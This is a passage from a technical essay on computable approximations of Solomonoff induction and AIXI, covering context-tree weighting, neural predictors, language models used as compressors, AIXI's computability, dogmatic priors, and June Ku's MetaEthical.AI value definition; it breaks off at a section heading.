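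Sterkenburg thinks people should openly accept that every computable learning method has an inductive bias, assumptions that make it succeed on some data and fail on others, and should study that bias. Subjective Bayesians, who hold that a prior expresses a person's own assumptions, accept this. The statistician Leonard Savage, one of the founders of that view, was not troubled that honest people might continue to disagree. Setting a resource limit is the most precise way to follow Sterkenburg's proposal, because a theorem then describes the data on which the method will do well. But the resulting prior lacks what made Solomonoff's special, the claim that one prior could serve for every computable pattern.

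### Context-tree weighting

Context-tree weighting, which Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published in 1995, is a computable mixture of variable-order Markov sources. In such a source, the probability of the next bit depends on the last few bits, and the number of bits that matter can vary. After a 1, for example, the last bit alone might determine the probability, while after a 0 earlier bits might matter too. A binary tree represents each source, with each leaf standing for a context and holding a probability for the next bit.

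The predictor mixes all such trees up to a maximum depth D. There are 458,330 of them for depth 5 and vastly more for depth 24, but a recursion avoids listing them. For each context s, let a and b be the numbers of zeros and ones that have followed s. Let K(a, b) be the probability of those bits if a single coin of unknown bias produced them. Then

$$P_s=\tfrac12\,K(a,b)+\tfrac12\,P_{0s}\,P_{1s}$$

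The first term covers the case where s is a leaf. The second covers the case where the tree splits s by the bit before it into the longer contexts 0s and 1s. At depth D there are no more splits, so P_s is K(a, b). The probability of the whole string is P_s for the empty context. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, note that updating this probability after each new bit takes time proportional only to D.

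This substitute is still a full probability assignment, and it gives more weight to trees with fewer splits. It also gives exact answers for its class. Its regret against any one tree is a few bits for the tree's shape, plus a term for learning the probability at each leaf, which grows only logarithmically with the amount of data. It loses every pattern that needs unbounded memory, such as a sequence with ones at the prime-numbered positions, however deep the trees are.

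Context-tree weighting also shows that Neth's problem can affect serious predictors that share most of their structure. On the sequence 000100010001…, predictors with maximum depths of 2 and 3 diverge. The last three bits always determine the next one, since 0 follows 100 and 1 follows 000, but the last two don't, because 00 is followed by 0 and 1 equally often. At half of all positions, the deeper predictor approaches certainty while the shallower one stays near 0.5. The two also polarise. The deeper one assigns a probability approaching 1 to the hypothesis that, in the long run, 0 follows 100 more often than it follows 000, while the shallower one assigns it probability zero. They fail to merge even though the deeper mixture contains every source in the shallower one.

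Solomonoff's ideal played little part in this method's success. Willems and his colleagues designed it for data compression, and its guarantee comes from the regret bound for mixtures, which holds for any list of sources. Researchers later described it as an approximation of Solomonoff induction and used it in agents modelled on AIXI. Like Solomonoff induction, it uses a weighted mixture that favours simple hypotheses, but such a mixture doesn't have to include every program.

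### Networks trained on the output of random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues used the ideal much more directly. Solomonoff's prior, M(x), cannot be calculated, but one can sample from it by feeding random bits to a universal machine and recording what it prints. Their method trains a neural network on such samples. To minimise its log loss, the network has to approximate the distribution they came from. With unlimited data, a large enough network and perfect training, it would reproduce M's predictions without running any programs itself.

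Since some programs never stop, the researchers actually sampled from a bounded prior:

$$M_{s,L,n}(x)=\sum_{p} 2^{-\text{length}(p)}$$

The sum runs over programs of at most L bits that print a string beginning with x within s steps, and n limits the length of the output. As the three bounds grow, these values rise towards M(x). The researchers created BrainPhoque, a universal language with seven main instructions, for the experiments and ran random programs in it for 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells. Each program could print up to 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17.

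The researchers trained five kinds of network in three sizes each: plain recurrent networks, recurrent networks with an added stack for memory, recurrent networks with an added tape for memory, LSTMs (recurrent networks designed to retain information for longer) and Transformers, the design behind most language models. The largest Transformer had only six layers. Each network trained for 500,000 steps, with 128 sequences per step.

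The clearest success was in a separate experiment on variable-order Markov sources, for which context-tree weighting gives the exact answer. On 6,000 new sequences of 256 bits, from trees up to 24 levels deep, the large Transformer and the large LSTM matched its total regret. This is good evidence that a network can learn to behave like a mixture over a huge number of hypotheses. But this mixture was computable, and the networks had trained on Markov data rather than the output of random programs.

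For the random programs there was no exact answer to compare with, so the researchers used an upper bound on the Solomonoff predictor's loss, based on a shortened version of the program that had generated each sequence. Each instruction adds log₂ 7, or about 2.8, bits to the bound, so a program of 20 instructions gives a bound of about 56 bits. All the networks did better than this bound without access to the programs, but that doesn't show how close they came to the ideal. The exact prior adds up every program that prints the same output, so the Solomonoff predictor's loss may be far below the bound, which the researchers describe as loose.

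Another experiment tested whether training on random programs helps with other tasks. On 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string or adding binary numbers, the Transformers were slightly more accurate than uniform guessing. They weren't compared with networks trained on another broad mixture of synthetic data, so it's unclear whether sampling from a *universal* machine made the difference.

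Unlike context-tree weighting, the networks could predict poorly on sequences longer than those they were trained on. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, the Transformers' predictions deteriorated rapidly after symbol 256, while the LSTMs' held up better. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, point out that the theory offers no guarantee outside the training distribution, even for a network that matches the exact predictor within it. The network's behavior there depends on its design.

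The choice of machine mattered most in the sampling of programs. When the researchers sampled instructions uniformly, only about 0.02% of programs produced output that they counted as interesting. They then fitted a simple model to the instructions in those programs and sampled from that instead, which raised the share to 2.5%. They had not yet retrained their networks on the improved data. They also proved that, under mild conditions, reweighting the programs preserves universality, because the result is exactly the Solomonoff prior of some other universal machine.

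The theorem shows that a designer can add a useful bias without giving up the guarantee in the limit. But that guarantee determines little, since both ways of sampling are equally universal and one yields more than a hundred times as much interesting data. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore want to favour programs that are relevant to human tasks.

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* proves a bound on the extra error when the training and test machines differ. If program lengths on the two machines differ by at most c bits, the extra error on data from the second machine's prior is at most of the order of c plus 4ᶜ times the gap that training left on the first. For c = 10, that multiplies the gap by about a million. A particular network may do much better than this upper bound, but a small training gap on one machine guarantees little about another. The same theorem gives a remedy, which is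 to devote a fraction λ of the training data to an important family of sources. The bound on average extra error in that family then depends on λ and the new training gap, however rare the family was before. If λ is a tenth, the new gap is multiplied by about ten. The designer has to specify which family matters, which is again a stated inductive bias.

Solomonoff's ideal provided an idea for where to get unlimited, varied training data and described what a perfect learner would do with them. But the experiments don't show that it made the networks better predictors than a less ambitious source of data would have.

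### Language models as compressors

Genewein and colleagues extend the argument to large language models. They propose that training on a large and varied body of text, code and mathematics resembles training on a biased but roughly universal mixture of programs. Their evidence includes compression experiments by Grégoire Delétang and colleagues. Any predictor can serve as a compressor, because an encoder can give short codes to symbols to which the predictor assigns high probability. Chinchilla 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2022 that was trained on text, compressed image patches to 48.0% of their original size, compared with 61.7% for the image format PNG. It compressed speech recordings to 21.0%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC.

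These results fit the idea that models trained on text pick up general patterns. However, a small Transformer with 3.2 million parameters compressed text to 17.0% of its original size but expanded the images to 215.8% of theirs. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers*, likewise found that small models could compress several kinds of data well if they had trained on them, but generally transferred poorly to new kinds. Training to predict text is therefore not enough to produce a general compressor, and nobody has established how much of the difference comes from model size and how much from the training data.

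The compression figures also show how much can depend on the universal machine. They leave out the size of the model. If the compressed file has to include Chinchilla itself, the image figure rises from 48% to about 14,000%, because the model takes up about 140 gigabytes and the data only one. Kolmogorov complexity permits either count. The first treats the model as part of the machine, and the second uses a machine without it. The two machines' measures of complexity never differ by more than a constant, but here the constant is about a trillion bits, so for any realistic amount of data the choice of machine determines whether the language model is an excellent compressor or a useless one.

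We also have direct evidence that language models depart from the ideal. If a Bayesian imagines further data drawn from its own predictions, its average prediction shouldn't change. Genewein and colleagues report that Fabian Falck and others tested advanced language models for a property of this kind and found systematic violations. They attribute the violations to the gap between a perfectly trained network and a real one, which they expect to shrink as networks grow but never to close. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes it hard to refute the hypothesis that language models approximate the ideal. Until someone can bound the gap independently, a model can be called an approximation whether or not it behaves like a Bayesian.

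### Simplicity in ordinary deep networks

Other researchers look for Solomonoff's preference for simplicity in networks not designed to have it. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied networks that learn Boolean functions, which map a list of zeros and ones to a single zero or one. With seven inputs, there are 128 possible lists and so 2¹²⁸ possible functions.

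The researchers set a network's parameters at random, recorded which function it computed, and repeated this to estimate each function's probability before training. Simple functions were far more likely. The probability of a function f roughly followed 2 to the power −C(f), where C(f) measures complexity using Lempel–Ziv compression, which finds repeated pieces. The number of functions with complexity C grows roughly as 2 to the power C, so the bias cancels the advantage that complex functions would otherwise have from being more numerous. The researchers used these probabilities as a prior and combined them with an estimate of how well functions of each complexity fit the data. This accurately predicted which functions trained networks would compute. They conclude that networks generalise well because this bias matches the structure in real data.

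Sterkenburg accepts that the finding is interesting and possibly important, but objects to treating the Lempel–Ziv measure as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity and the network's bias as one for Solomonoff's prior. The experiment identifies one computable bias, tied to one family of compression methods. The theorems about Solomonoff's prior don't carry over to it, because no computable predictor is universally reliable. Mingard and colleagues can reply that other complexity measures give similar results, so the finding doesn't depend on one compressor. This agreement makes the bias look more robust, but it doesn't show that the computable measures are close to an uncomputable one, since they may all miss the same patterns.

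The same caution applies to studies that measure the complexity of the networks themselves. *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity* (2025) reports that an estimate of algorithmic complexity tracked the training of networks with two-valued weights better than entropy, a standard measure of randomness. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026) applies a different estimate to 100 pretrained networks and compares their weights with random ones. Kolmogorov complexity is only upper semicomputable, so a search can lower the estimate of an object's complexity but cannot, in general, establish that the estimate has reached the true value. These estimates may usefully describe training whether or not they are close to the true values.

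Some papers make the stronger claim in their titles, such as Young and Witbrock's *Transformers as Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2025). Sterkenburg's objection to the word "approximation" applies directly to any such claim. The claim is meaningful only with a machine fixed in advance and a measure of how close the Transformer comes to Solomonoff induction.

Mingard and colleagues' explanation relies only on the computable measure. The ideal would add to it by correctly predicting how networks behave on data where the two measures differ. For example, a short program can print the binary digits of π, but a Lempel–Ziv compressor can barely shorten them. Evidence that ordinary networks learn to predict such sequences would therefore favour the ideal over its substitute.

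## Why choosing is harder to approximate than predicting

A small estimation error makes a forecast only slightly worse, but it can lead an agent to take a completely different action, which then affects what the agent observes next. AIXI therefore has these problems in addition to those of Solomonoff induction.

### How AIXI chooses

At each turn the agent takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r between 0 and 1. An environment ν gives the probability of any sequence of percepts for any sequence of actions. AIXI relies on a mixture ξ of all lower semicomputable environments:

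$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

The double bar separates the percepts, which come from the environment, from the actions, which come from the agent. The weight of an environment is usually 2 to the power −K, where K is the length of its shortest description. To plan from turn t to turn m, AIXI alternates between maximising over its own actions and averaging over percepts:

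$$\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\left(\gamma_t r_t+\dots+\gamma_m r_m\right)\,\xi(e_{t:m}\mid\text{history}\,\|\,a_{t:m})$$

The discount factors γ usually make later rewards count for less, and their sum is finite.

Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons on each of two turns and does not discount future rewards. The safe button always gives a reward of 0.5. The risky button gives either 1 every time, to which the agent assigns credence 0.4, or 0 every time, to which it assigns 0.6. If the agent presses the safe button first, it learns nothing and should press it again, for a total of 1. If it presses the risky button first, it can repeat a success and abandon a failure, so the expected total is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. The agent therefore presses the risky button first, although its expected reward on that turn is lower, because each maximisation takes account of what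 the agent will have learned by then.

Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is uncomputable on every universal machine, with an argument much like Putnam's. If AIXI's policy were computable, there would be a computable environment that gave reward 0 as long as the agent followed that policy, and reward 1 on every turn after the agent first departed from it. This environment would have some weight w in the mixture. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own behaviour, so the value it expected from following its policy would fall towards 0 and eventually below w. But the environment would have matched every percept so far, so its weight would not have fallen, and the expected value of departing would be at least w. AIXI would therefore depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

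### Exact ties

Suppose a program produces estimates that converge to the value of each action. If one action is better, its estimate eventually takes the lead for good. If two actions have exactly the same value, the lead can change forever. Here the true value of both actions is 0.6:

| Steps of computation | Estimate for left | Estimate for right | Current choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.55 | Right |
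| 100 | 0.59 | 0.58 | Left |
| 1,000 | 0.597 | 0.599 | Right |
| 10,000 | 0.5999 | 0.5998 | Left |

When two actions have equal value, the agent loses nothing by taking either, but the program's choice between them may never converge. The program also cannot confirm the tie, because true values that differ by one part in a billion could have produced the same estimates so far.

Leike turns this into a proof of hardness using a program P and environments numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, where environment i has weight 2⁻⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾. A "sure" button gives reward 1 forever in every environment. A "test" button gives reward 1 forever in environment i if P halts on input i, and nothing otherwise. If we have seen P halt on inputs 0 to 9, the test button is worth at least 1 − 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.9990. If P halts on every input except 12, the test button is worth about 0.99988. If P halts on every input, the test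 button is worth exactly 1, the same as the sure button. An agent that breaks ties in favour of the test button therefore presses it only if P halts on every input, and no program can make guesses about this that converge on the right answer for every P.

The proof depends on the tie-breaking rule, since an agent that always pressed the sure button would also be optimal without computing anything. But an agent facing an arbitrary choice doesn't know in advance that a particular action is at least as good as the other.

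The remedy is to accept an epsilon-optimal policy, whose expected value is within epsilon of the best possible after every history. One way to get one is to change the current choice only when another option's estimated value is higher by more than a fixed margin. Suppose the margin is 0.004. Once all the estimates are within 0.001 of the true values, every further change raises the true value by more than 0.002, so the changes must stop. The final choice is then within 0.006 of the best. The margin must shrink from turn to turn so that the losses don't accumulate. Leike and Hutter, who round the values to a grid instead, note that epsilon itself can shrink towards zero at any computable rate. But nobody can tell when the last change has occurred, so the choice is limit computable but not computable.

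### Environments that may end

AIXI's mixture includes environments that may stop producing percepts, for the same reason that Solomonoff's prior includes programs that stall. Hutter's original definition of AIXI with an infinite horizon handles these badly. It uses what Leike and Hutter call the iterative value function, which at the start of a history is

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\lim_{m\to\infty}\sum_{e_{1:m}}\left(\gamma_1r_1+\dots+\gamma_mr_m\right)\nu(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

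where Γ is the sum of all the discount factors. For each m, the formula counts only histories that last at least m turns. In the limit, a reward counts only if the environment goes on forever.

Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment, while another gives a reward of 0.01 and leads to an endless future with no further rewards. The iterative value of the first action is zero, so the agent takes the second. The definition was meant to make the agent maximise expected reward, and here it does not.

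The recursive value function counts each reward with the probability that the agent receives it:

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\sum_{m=1}^{\infty}\sum_{e_{1:m}}\gamma_m r_m\,\nu(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

This function gives the right answer in the example, and the two functions agree whenever the environment is certain to last forever. It is also easier to approximate because no reward is negative, so considering more turns or finding more programs that produce a given history can only raise the sum. At later turns the agent must divide by the probability of the history so far, so the value is a ratio of two rising quantities. This makes the value limit computable, like Solomonoff's predictions.

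With the iterative function, looking further ahead can remove rewards already counted, because some histories turn out to end. Whether a history continues forever is a second-level question, like the question about programs that makes the measure mixture hard to approximate.

Accepting a near-optimal action doesn't avoid this problem. For a suitable universal machine, Leike and Hutter construct a choice between a button that gives a reward of 1/2 forever and one that gives a reward of 1 for as long as a given program keeps halting on successive inputs. If the program ever fails to halt, the environment ends and none of the second button's rewards in that environment count. The two buttons always differ in value by at least 1/8, so even an agent that accepts any action within 1/9 of optimal must determine whether the program halts on every input.

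### The levels of AIXI

Leike and Hutter's main theorem combines the two repairs. On every universal machine, there is an epsilon-optimal AIXI with an infinite horizon that is limit computable, provided that it uses the recursive value function. Their results for different versions of the agent are as follows:

| Agent | Exactly optimal policy | Epsilon-optimal policy | At least as hard as |
|---|---|---|---|
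| AIXI, iterative value, infinite horizon | Limit computable with an oracle for second-level questions | Limit computable with a halting oracle | "Does this program halt on every input?" |
| AIXI, iterative value, fixed lifetime | Limit computable with a halting oracle | Limit computable | The halting problem |
| AIXI, recursive value, either horizon | Limit computable with a halting oracle | Limit computable | The halting problem |
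| Agent that knows its environment, which is computable and never ends | Limit computable | Computable | No bound given |

The entries in the two middle columns are upper bounds. The bottom row shows the effect of ties alone. When the environment is known, a program can calculate the value of each action to any precision, because discounting makes the distant future negligible, but it still can't confirm an exact tie. Requiring an exactly optimal action raises the bound by one level in every row. Not knowing the environment raises it by another, and using the iterative function with an infinite horizon adds one more. A fixed lifetime removes this last increase, because the agent no longer needs to know whether the environment lasts forever.

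The lower bounds in the last column hold for specially chosen universal machines, so iterative AIXI with an infinite horizon is not limit computable on some machines, even approximately. For exactly optimal AIXI with the recursive value function, the lower and upper bounds do not match. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, therefore write only that AIXI "may be" as hard as the upper bound when exact optimality is required.

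Randomising is another way to deal with exact equality. A reflective oracle answers whether a randomised program gives a certain output with probability above p, even if the program consults the oracle. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would be wrong. But the oracle is allowed to answer randomly when the probability is exactly p. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability 1/2, and there is no contradiction.

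At least one reflective oracle is limit computable. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues use it in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) to construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses for a player who is uncertain which strategies in the class the others are using. Ordinary AIXI is less computable than the environments it considers, so it can't include an agent equal to itself among its hypotheses. A version of AIXI with a reflective oracle can, and Wyeth and Hutter point out that this version has a randomised anytime algorithm. This extends what limit computable agents can model, but it gives no more information about when to stop computing.

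### Goals other than reward

AIXI maximises a reward signal. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends it to any continuous utility function over whole histories, where continuity means that sufficiently late events make arbitrarily little difference to utility. Without this condition, there may be no optimal policy. For example, if an agent's only reward is 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button at turn t, it always does better by pressing one turn later, but it gets nothing if it never presses.

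Using a general utility function requires deciding what the missing probability in a semimeasure means. It is usually interpreted as the chance that the agent dies, in which case the agent keeps the rewards it has already earned. Wyeth and Hutter propose treating it as ignorance about what would come next, and assuming the worst possible continuation. When rewards are never negative and can be zero, both interpretations give the recursive value.

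In other cases the interpretation can reverse the agent's choice. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 gives a reward of 1 with no risk, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the environment before the reward arrives. The reward at turn t is multiplied by 2⁻ᵗ. Always taking action 1 has a value of 1. Always taking action 2 has a value of 2/3 if the end is death. But if the end is only a gap in the agent's knowledge, the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 each turn, so always taking action 2 has a value of 4/3.

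The ignorance interpretation has a computational advantage. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if the utility function is continuous, non-negative and lower semicomputable, and the environment's semimeasure is lower semicomputable, then the initial optimal value is lower semicomputable too. On the death interpretation, this can fail when rewards are negative, because finding that a history continues may lower its value. They add that the result doesn't directly improve the main theorem about AIXI, which needs only limit computable values. Choosing between two actions also remains a problem, because their estimated values can keep overtaking each other even if both only rise.

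### What near-optimality leaves open

Epsilon-optimality restricts an agent's expected value under its prior, but it may hardly restrict what the agent does. Suppose the prior gives a probability of 0.999 to an environment that pays 0.6 at every turn whatever happens. It gives 0.001 to one in which the first action decides everything: left leads to a reward of 1 at every turn, and right to a reward of 0. With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, starting with left is worth

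$$0.999\times0.6+0.001\times1=0.6004$$

and starting with right is worth 0.5994. Let one agent press left at every turn and another press right at every turn. After the first turn neither environment responds to the agent's actions, so both agents are epsilon-optimal for an epsilon of 0.01. They never take the same action, and if the second environment is the real one, the first agent gets everything and the other gets nothing.

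This prior covers only two environments, but we can make it universal by mixing in any universal prior with a weight of one millionth. This changes the values at the start by at most a millionth. The agents also need a shared plan for what to do if they see a reward that neither environment would give. A guarantee about expected value under a universal prior therefore implies little about performance in an environment with low weight, as is also true of approximate prediction.

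Near-optimality at the start is weaker still. If each reward counts for 1% less than the one before, the first 459 turns account for 99% of the total weight. A finite table with AIXI's action for every possible history up to that length would come within 0.01 of AIXI's value at the start, however badly the agent acted afterwards. Any finite table is computable, so Leike and Hutter conclude in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that computable policies come arbitrarily close to AIXI by this measure. But their argument doesn't provide a method for filling in the table.

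### Priors that can fix an agent's behaviour

Even exact AIXI gives weak direction, because its behaviour depends so much on the universal machine. Leike and Hutter prove this with what they call a dogmatic prior. Choose any computable policy π and any universal mixture ξ, and define an environment that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π but pays 0 forever once it departs from π. This "hell" environment is lower semicomputable, so AIXI must consider it. Now form the prior

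$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\text{hell}+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This is also a universal mixture. With ε = 0.01, the hell environment has 100 times the weight of ξ. While the agent follows π, the two make identical predictions, so no evidence can change that ratio. Departing from π is worth at most 1/101, or about 0.0099. AIXI therefore follows π as long as π's expected value under ξ is above 0.01.

The same prior would barely harm a predictor. Since ξ has a weight of 0.005, the regret bound limits the extra log loss to less than eight bits, no matter how much data there is. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it forecasts, so data eventually correct a bad prior. AIXI sees only the consequences of the actions it takes, so it learns the true value of its own policy but may never learn what would have happened under another.

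A dogmatic prior can make AIXI perform very badly. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, it can commit AIXI to a policy that is right a third of the time, when tossing a coin would be right half the time. It can also make AIXI keep pulling one lever of a slot machine forever, as long as that lever pays something on average. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its expected reward under a universal prior, and AIXI has the highest score if the measure uses AIXI's own prior. Under a different universal prior, AIXI can score close to zero, and under another, an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum.

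AIXI is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. If a rival policy does better than the original in some environment, the two must act differently after some history. Another computable environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the original policy's action and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse there, so it doesn't do at least as well as the original in every environment.

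Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the machines that produce dogmatic priors are unnatural, but ruling them out on that basis would require a definition of a natural machine, and nobody has found a satisfactory one. We could require that each candidate machine and some reference machine be able to simulate each other using short introductory programs. This would exclude complicated dogmas but not simple ones. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs an introductory program of only seven bits to simulate the reference machine, and the reference machine needs only a short one to simulate the dogmatic machine if π is simple. The requirement also doesn't determine which reference machine to use.

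Some problems avoid this difficulty. AIXI does succeed at sequence prediction if it plans just one turn ahead, because the risk of hell later doesn't affect an agent that maximizes only its next reward. Bayesian agents also approach the best possible value in a class of fully observable environments where they can always return to earlier states, if they plan further and further ahead. The difficulty arises when an agent plans for the long term in a class of environments that includes irreversible mistakes.

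### A weaker goal that an agent can reach in the limit

Leike and Hutter respond by looking for a goal that doesn't depend on the prior. A policy is weakly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in the class, its average shortfall from the best possible value tends to zero:

$$\frac1t\sum_{k=1}^{t}\left(V^*_\nu(h_k)-V^\pi_\nu(h_k)\right)\to0$$

Here h_k is the history before turn k, V* is the best value available after it, and V^π is the value of the agent's policy. AIXI does not meet this condition, because it may stop exploring too soon. Tor Lattimore introduced an agent that does, BayesExp, in 2013. At each decision point it calculates how much it could expect to learn about which environment it is in. If this exceeds a threshold, it spends a period exploring in the most informative way. Otherwise it takes one action as AIXI would. The threshold falls over time, but slowly enough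 that exploration takes up a vanishing share of the turns.

BayesExp relies on exactly optimal policies, so Leike and Hutter expect it isn't limit computable. They replace its exploration policy with one whose error is at most half the exploration threshold, and its reward-seeking policy with one whose error at turn t is at most 2⁻ᵗ. The resulting agent is limit computable and still weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. This result requires the agent's effective horizon, the period that contains nearly all the remaining discount weight, to grow slowly enough. Discounting by a constant percentage satisfies this condition, but some slower forms do not.

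This is an advantage over AIXI, since the guarantee holds for every universal machine. But the goal itself is questionable. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent can achieve it by walking into a trap, a situation it can't escape. Even the best policy may get almost no reward there, so the agent's shortfall is small. BayesExp also has to explore even when it expects exploring to be extremely dangerous or to lose it a great deal of reward.

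The guarantee also fails if the agent stops the approximation at a computable stage on each turn. Its policy is then computable, and in an environment that rewards only departures from that policy, the agent gets no reward while the best available value stays close to 1.

### AIXItl and MC-AIXI-CTW

AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, considers only programs that have at most l bits and run for at most t steps per turn. Each program must output an action and an estimate of its own future value. AIXItl first searches for proofs, up to a fixed length, that a program never overestimates that value. At each turn, it runs all the programs with such proofs and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate.

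This preserves a form of optimality, because no program within the limits can justify a higher estimate with a short enough proof. But each turn takes on the order of t × 2ˡ steps, which for programs of up to 100 bits is about 10³⁰ times the time allowed for one program. The need for proofs is another weakness. Leike describes a universal prior, the "Gödel prior", that stops AIXItl from acting because its proof system can't prove the required facts about the policies. Wyeth and Hutter note that lower semicomputable values help to show that AIXItl converges as its limits grow, but that the result also depends on the strength of the proof system.

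MC-AIXI-CTW was the first approximation of AIXI that could run on ordinary tasks. Joel Veness and others presented it in *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) and published it in a journal in 2011. It replaces the universal mixture with context-tree weighting, extended so that predictions depend on the agent's actions. According to *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), the number of nodes in memory grows at most in proportion to the product of the number of turns, the maximum depth of the trees and the length of a percept's code. Instead of computing the full alternation of maxima and averages, the agent samples possible futures from its model and concentrates on the actions that look promising.

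The agent was tested on small problems, including finding cheese in a maze, tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with a predictable habit. It started without the rules and learned from its observations and rewards. Given enough experience and search time, it came close to optimal play on the smaller tasks. The hardest task was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent could see only part of the maze. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

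MC-AIXI-CTW keeps AIXI's general design, which combines a weighted mixture that favours simple models with planning that takes account of what the agent will learn. Like any use of context-tree weighting, it gives up universality, and its sampling gives only rough estimates of each action's value. The agent also made random exploratory moves, which AIXI's definition doesn't call for, at a rate that fell over time. Its results show that the design can work with a modest class of models. The theorem about epsilon-optimal AIXI doesn't explain these results, because it concerns the limit of a computation over all lower semicomputable environments. MC-AIXI-CTW would not approach that limit even with unlimited time, because its class of models stays fixed.

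## Definitions of value that can be written as a program but not run

AIXI needs someone to supply its goal, either as a reward signal or as a utility function. Several researchers have tried to define that goal, usually as what people would want after ideal reflection. The most detailed attempt is MetaEthical.AI, a program that June Ku released in 2019. It would derive a utility function for an AI system from the values of the world's adults. Nobody can run it, because *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019) assumes unlimited computation and a complete model of the world.

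We may be unable to evaluate a definition of value for several reasons. It may be uncomputable, meaning that no program can carry it out. It may be infeasible, meaning that a program could carry it out, but only with more time or memory than anyone will ever have. It may be undefined, meaning that some of its terms have no exact meaning yet. Or it may require information that no one has. The reason matters because an uncomputable step needs a substitute, while an undefined one needs more philosophical work to make it exact.

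### From a brain to a utility function

Ku's program takes as inputs a causal model of the world and causal models of the adult human brains in it. A causal model, in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's sense, specifies how each variable depends on others, so one can work out the effects of changing one of them. Ku's *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019) describes what the program then does.

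It first looks for a decision algorithm that describes each brain in terms of credences and preferences instead of physical states. Each candidate comes with a function f that translates brain states into states of the algorithm. We can let the brain change physically and then translate the result, or translate first and let the algorithm take its next step. Both routes must lead to the same place. If T is the brain's transition and D is the algorithm's, the requirement is roughly

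$$f(T(b))=D(f(b))\quad\text{for every brain state } b$$

An algorithm with a single state that never changes can also meet this condition, but it is useless as a candidate. Ku therefore favours candidates that compress the brain's transitions well, explain as much of the brain as possible and are charitable, meaning that their credences are coherent and their choices serve their preferences. Suppose a man waters a plastic plant every morning. He may think it is alive, or he may know it is plastic and enjoy the routine. The program can distinguish these readings because it uses his brain's responses to every possible input, including being told that the plant is plastic. The charity criterion counts against a third reading, in which he knows the plant is plastic and waters it to make it grow.

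The program next works out what the algorithm's states are about. The simplest states refer only to sensory events. Others combine these using logic and causation, so a thought about fire might refer to whatever causes a certain warmth and flicker. One critic suggested that preferences belong to our model of a person rather than to the brain itself. Ku replied that physical states really are beliefs and desires when they play the right role. The critic later objected that a perfect predictor could model a brain using physics alone, so it is unclear who would find an interpretation in terms of beliefs and desires a better explanation. The program avoids this question by considering only descriptions in the form of a decision algorithm, even if a physical description of the brain would be shorter.

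Some of a person's preferences are about what to value or how to decide, not what to do. Ku calls these higher-order preferences and defines the person's *rational utility function* as the one their own decision algorithm would arrive at if it satisfied these preferences better, without unrelated distortions of value. Ku first tried to extract the higher-order preferences and apply them directly, but came to think that brains are too messy for this. The program instead simulates all possible continuations of the person and combines the utility functions they end up with. Each continuation's weight depends on how well it satisfies the person's higher-order preferences, how far it remains the same agent, and how likely it is.

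For example, suppose a scientist wants to outdo her rivals but also wants to keep only the desires that survive careful reflection. The numbers here are invented, and multiplying them is only one way to combine the three factors:

| Continuation | Meets her standards | Same agent | Likelihood | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She reflects for years and stops caring about her rivals | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.072 |
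| She never reflects on it and goes on caring | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.240 |
| A brain injury makes her stop caring | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.003 |

The unreflective continuation has the most weight because it is so likely. Without the likelihood column, the reflective one would have the most, 0.72 against 0.30. So whether her "rational" values include beating her rivals depends on how someone sets the weights, and a definition in words could easily leave those weights unspecified.

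Finally, the program expresses everyone's utility functions in terms of things in the world so that it can compare them, then combines them with a social welfare function. Ku likens the result to a centre of gravity between people's values.

### Which steps are uncomputable

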